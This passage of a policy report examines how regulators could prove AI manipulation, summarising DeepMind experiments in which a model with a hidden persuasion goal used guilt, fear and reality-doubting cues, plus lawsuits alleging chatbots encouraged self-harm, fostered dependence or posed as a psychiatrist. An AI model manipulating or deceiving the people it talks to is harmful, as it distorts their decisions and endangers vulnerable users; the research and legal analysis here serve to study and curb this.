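The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how hard it is to link a manipulative technique to its effect. Some of the 10,101 participants said how far they supported a policy, such as ending tax breaks for private schools. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and others chose between two nutritional supplements. All of them then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, or read cards that also favoured one side.

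Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the UK, for example, they could donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group or invest an extra £1.

The researchers used a second language model to check every response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the tested model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the hidden goal.

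The goal itself seems to have produced some of the manipulation. In separate conversations with simulated users, cues appeared in 22.3% of responses when the model had only a hidden goal, compared with 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide.

The next table covers participants who initially opposed the option that the model or the cards promoted. It shows the share who switched sides, calculated from the researchers' counts.

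| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of cues but barely changed how many people switched. The small differences on policy and finance could be due to chance. On health, the instruction clearly helped, and the model without it did no better than the cards.

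The model affected people's actions less than their opinions. In the finance experiments, between 60% and 62% of those who talked to the model invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. On policy and health, the model had no significant effect on what people did with their money.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when it maligned others or made the person it was talking to doubt their surroundings. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and these are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

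### Why counting tactics is not enough

If an authority found a thousand guilt-inducing messages in the records of Ruth's app, it would have good evidence of a technique but would still need to show that the messages worked. The finance results suggest how small the provable effect might be. Of every 100 people who opposed the promoted fund, 65 switched when the researchers told the model to manipulate them, and 62 switched without that instruction. Even if that gap is real, the instruction made the difference for only about 3 of the 65, assuming it put nobody off switching. The true effect of the tactics could be larger, because the model probably used some of them without being told to.

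Someone suing for damages usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. None of those 65 people could show that the instruction to manipulate had changed their decision. But an authority doesn't have to identify the three people affected, because Article 5 also covers distorting the behaviour of a group.

It would also have to persuade a court that the messages were manipulative. The software that counted the cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult. In a small exercise with difficult examples, experts agreed only slightly with the software, and they agreed with lay people no more than chance would predict. A company accused of manipulation could probably find a respectable expert who would call its messages ordinary persuasion.

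Evidence from one country may not hold in another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to take action on policy and health, but talking about those topics strengthened their existing views less often. A company facing a case in France could reasonably object to evidence from Britain, and more strongly to evidence about a different product.

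The experiments were limited because the researchers invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants, who risked a few pounds at most, might be more careful with their savings. Google DeepMind was also testing its own model, and its measure of success counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The health cards were made to look like reviews by ordinary users and were unusually persuasive, so the model may look weaker on health than it was.

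Researchers may not inflict the significant harm that Article 5 requires, so no ethical experiment could test for it. Akbulut and colleagues also left out companionship and romance, the subject of many of the lawsuits.

### The AI Act's enforcement record

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and gained the power to investigate and fine them on 2 August 2026.

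Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered the safety and security of models and how developers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set is known to have covered manipulation specifically. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also pointed to a problem other than manipulation.

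No fine under the disclosure rules in Article 50 appears to have become public either, which is less surprising because those rules had applied for only four months. National authorities may also have opened cases without announcing them.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argued for using the new enforcement powers early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Fining American companies also carries political risk. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

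People can now report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The whistleblower tool may matter more for manipulation, because Ruth can complain about a message, but only someone inside the company is likely to know that it trained the app to stop people leaving.

### What the chatbot cases are about

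| Who acted | Against whom | Main issue | Result or filing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Replika | Privacy law, including weak age checks | €5 million fine |
| Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida | Character.AI and Google | Negligence and dangerous design | Settled in January 2026 |
| Kentucky | Character.AI | Consumer and data protection | Filed in January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Character.AI | A chatbot that allegedly posed as a psychiatrist | Filed in May 2026 |
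| Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Filed in October 2026 |

People have raised concerns about how the companion app Replika affects its users' emotions, but the fine it drew was for breaking the GDPR, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). An authority can test an age check by trying to sign up as a child, without having to show that the app influenced anyone.

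Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had failed to step in. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and rejected the defence that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

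Kentucky's case comes closer to manipulation. Its complaint alleges that Character.AI's products encourage isolation and "psychological manipulation", and quotes chatbots advising users to starve or cut themselves. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* says it is unclear how those chats came about. A court might want to know what the user had written earlier and whether anyone had steered the chatbot towards self-harm. The legal claims are about consumer and data protection, including the reuse of personal data to train the company's model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*.

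CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania's lawsuit concerns a chatbot that allegedly said it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Pennsylvania may have an easier job proving its case because it can look the number up.

The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. But they rely on consumer protection law, arguing that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They can try to prove this by comparing the company's public statements with what it knew. They also claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to residents' health and safety. No state has proved its allegations in court, and OpenAI defends its safety measures.

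Florida sued OpenAI in June. The state wants a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companion chatbots from companies such as Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI affect children. Since then it has narrowed its approach to AI. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could produce thousands of fake customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency now concentrates on companies that make false claims about their AI products. The FTC would therefore be more likely to pursue a company that falsely advertised its companion chatbot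 as safe than one whose chatbot made people feel guilty.

No lawsuit under California's SB 243 appears to have become public by early December 2026, although people have been able to sue since January. In September the state replaced its rules for minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. A child can sue under it only after suffering actual harm, and some claims require a financial loss above $1,000 or "serious emotional distress". The law does not define that phrase, according to Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door*, so families may have to argue at length over how much distress is enough. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

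Winning a lawsuit may achieve little if the company runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell its business. Two days later, 40 state attorneys general warned that any sale would have to address the risks to minors and the sensitive conversations the company had stored, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. Those conversations could be evidence in later cases, but they also record what children said in private.

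### Ways to make proof easier

**Access to company records** would help most in showing whether a technique works. But comparing how many users stayed after each kind of farewell reply could mislead an authority, because the app may send its most emotional replies to the users most attached to it, who might have stayed anyway. A better test would give departing users one kind of reply or the other at random. An authority could ask the company for any such test it had already run.

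The AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. For the AI systems it supervises, it can send either a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a formal decision backed by fines, according to Mondaq. Privacy may be the hardest problem for apps like Ruth's, since users tell their companions things they would tell nobody else. The authority could limit the intrusion by having the company remove names, or by running its analysis on the company's computers and taking only the totals.

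**Outside audits** could find problems before anyone is hurt. SB 1119 is the first US law to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Auditors could also read a chatbot's instructions to check whether a notice about its purpose was honest.

An audit's results depend on how the auditor tests. In Google DeepMind's research, conversations with simulated users contained manipulative cues more than twice as often as those with real people, so an audit that relied on simulated users could exaggerate the problem. Testing only with adults might miss effects on children. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient.

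Under **a reversed burden of proof**, an authority would only have to show that Ruth's app sends guilt-inducing replies when users say goodbye. The company would then have to prove that the replies neither distorted decisions nor were likely to cause significant harm. A good argument for this is that the company has the records and chose the training. But it is difficult to prove that something harmed nobody, and courts may be reluctant to presume guilt when the fine can reach 7% of turnover.

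A milder version would presume an effect only if the company had deleted its records or refused to hand them over. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 takes a similar approach to compensation for defective products, including software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

**Bans on specific features** avoid most of these problems because the authority doesn't have to prove any effect. Under SB 1119, a chatbot's default settings for children must turn off notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. An inspector could check this with a test account and a clock. The same law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise", which is much harder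 to check because people disagree about how much praise is too much.

The EU added a ban of this kind on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The fines are as high as those for manipulation, but an authority can build much of its case from the system's output and doesn't have to show that anyone's decision changed.

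Banning specific features probably works best against obvious tactics, such as a goodbye message that makes users feel guilty for leaving, while records and audits are more useful for tactics that aren't on any list of banned features.

### Companies abroad and open models

These laws can apply to companies based abroad. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and SB 1119 covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Italy has already fined the American company that makes Replika.

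Collecting a fine is harder when the company has no staff, bank account or property within the authority's reach. A large company has customers and revenue to protect, but a small operator could ignore the fine and reopen under a new name. App stores and payment companies could cut it off, which would probably hurt it more than an unpaid fine. An AI companion that runs on an ordinary website and takes cryptocurrency might still be able to keep operating.

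Enforcement is harder with openly released models, which people can download and run themselves. If a company builds Ruth's companion on one, an authority can still order that company to change the app. But if Ruth runs the model on her own laptop, no company has a record of her conversations or can switch the companion off. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have, so testing before release matters more than it does for a chatbot that the developer can update.

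If she ran the companion herself, there would also be one less reason to manipulate her, because there would be no subscription to protect. But a model that had learned in training to make people feel guilty about leaving might still do so.
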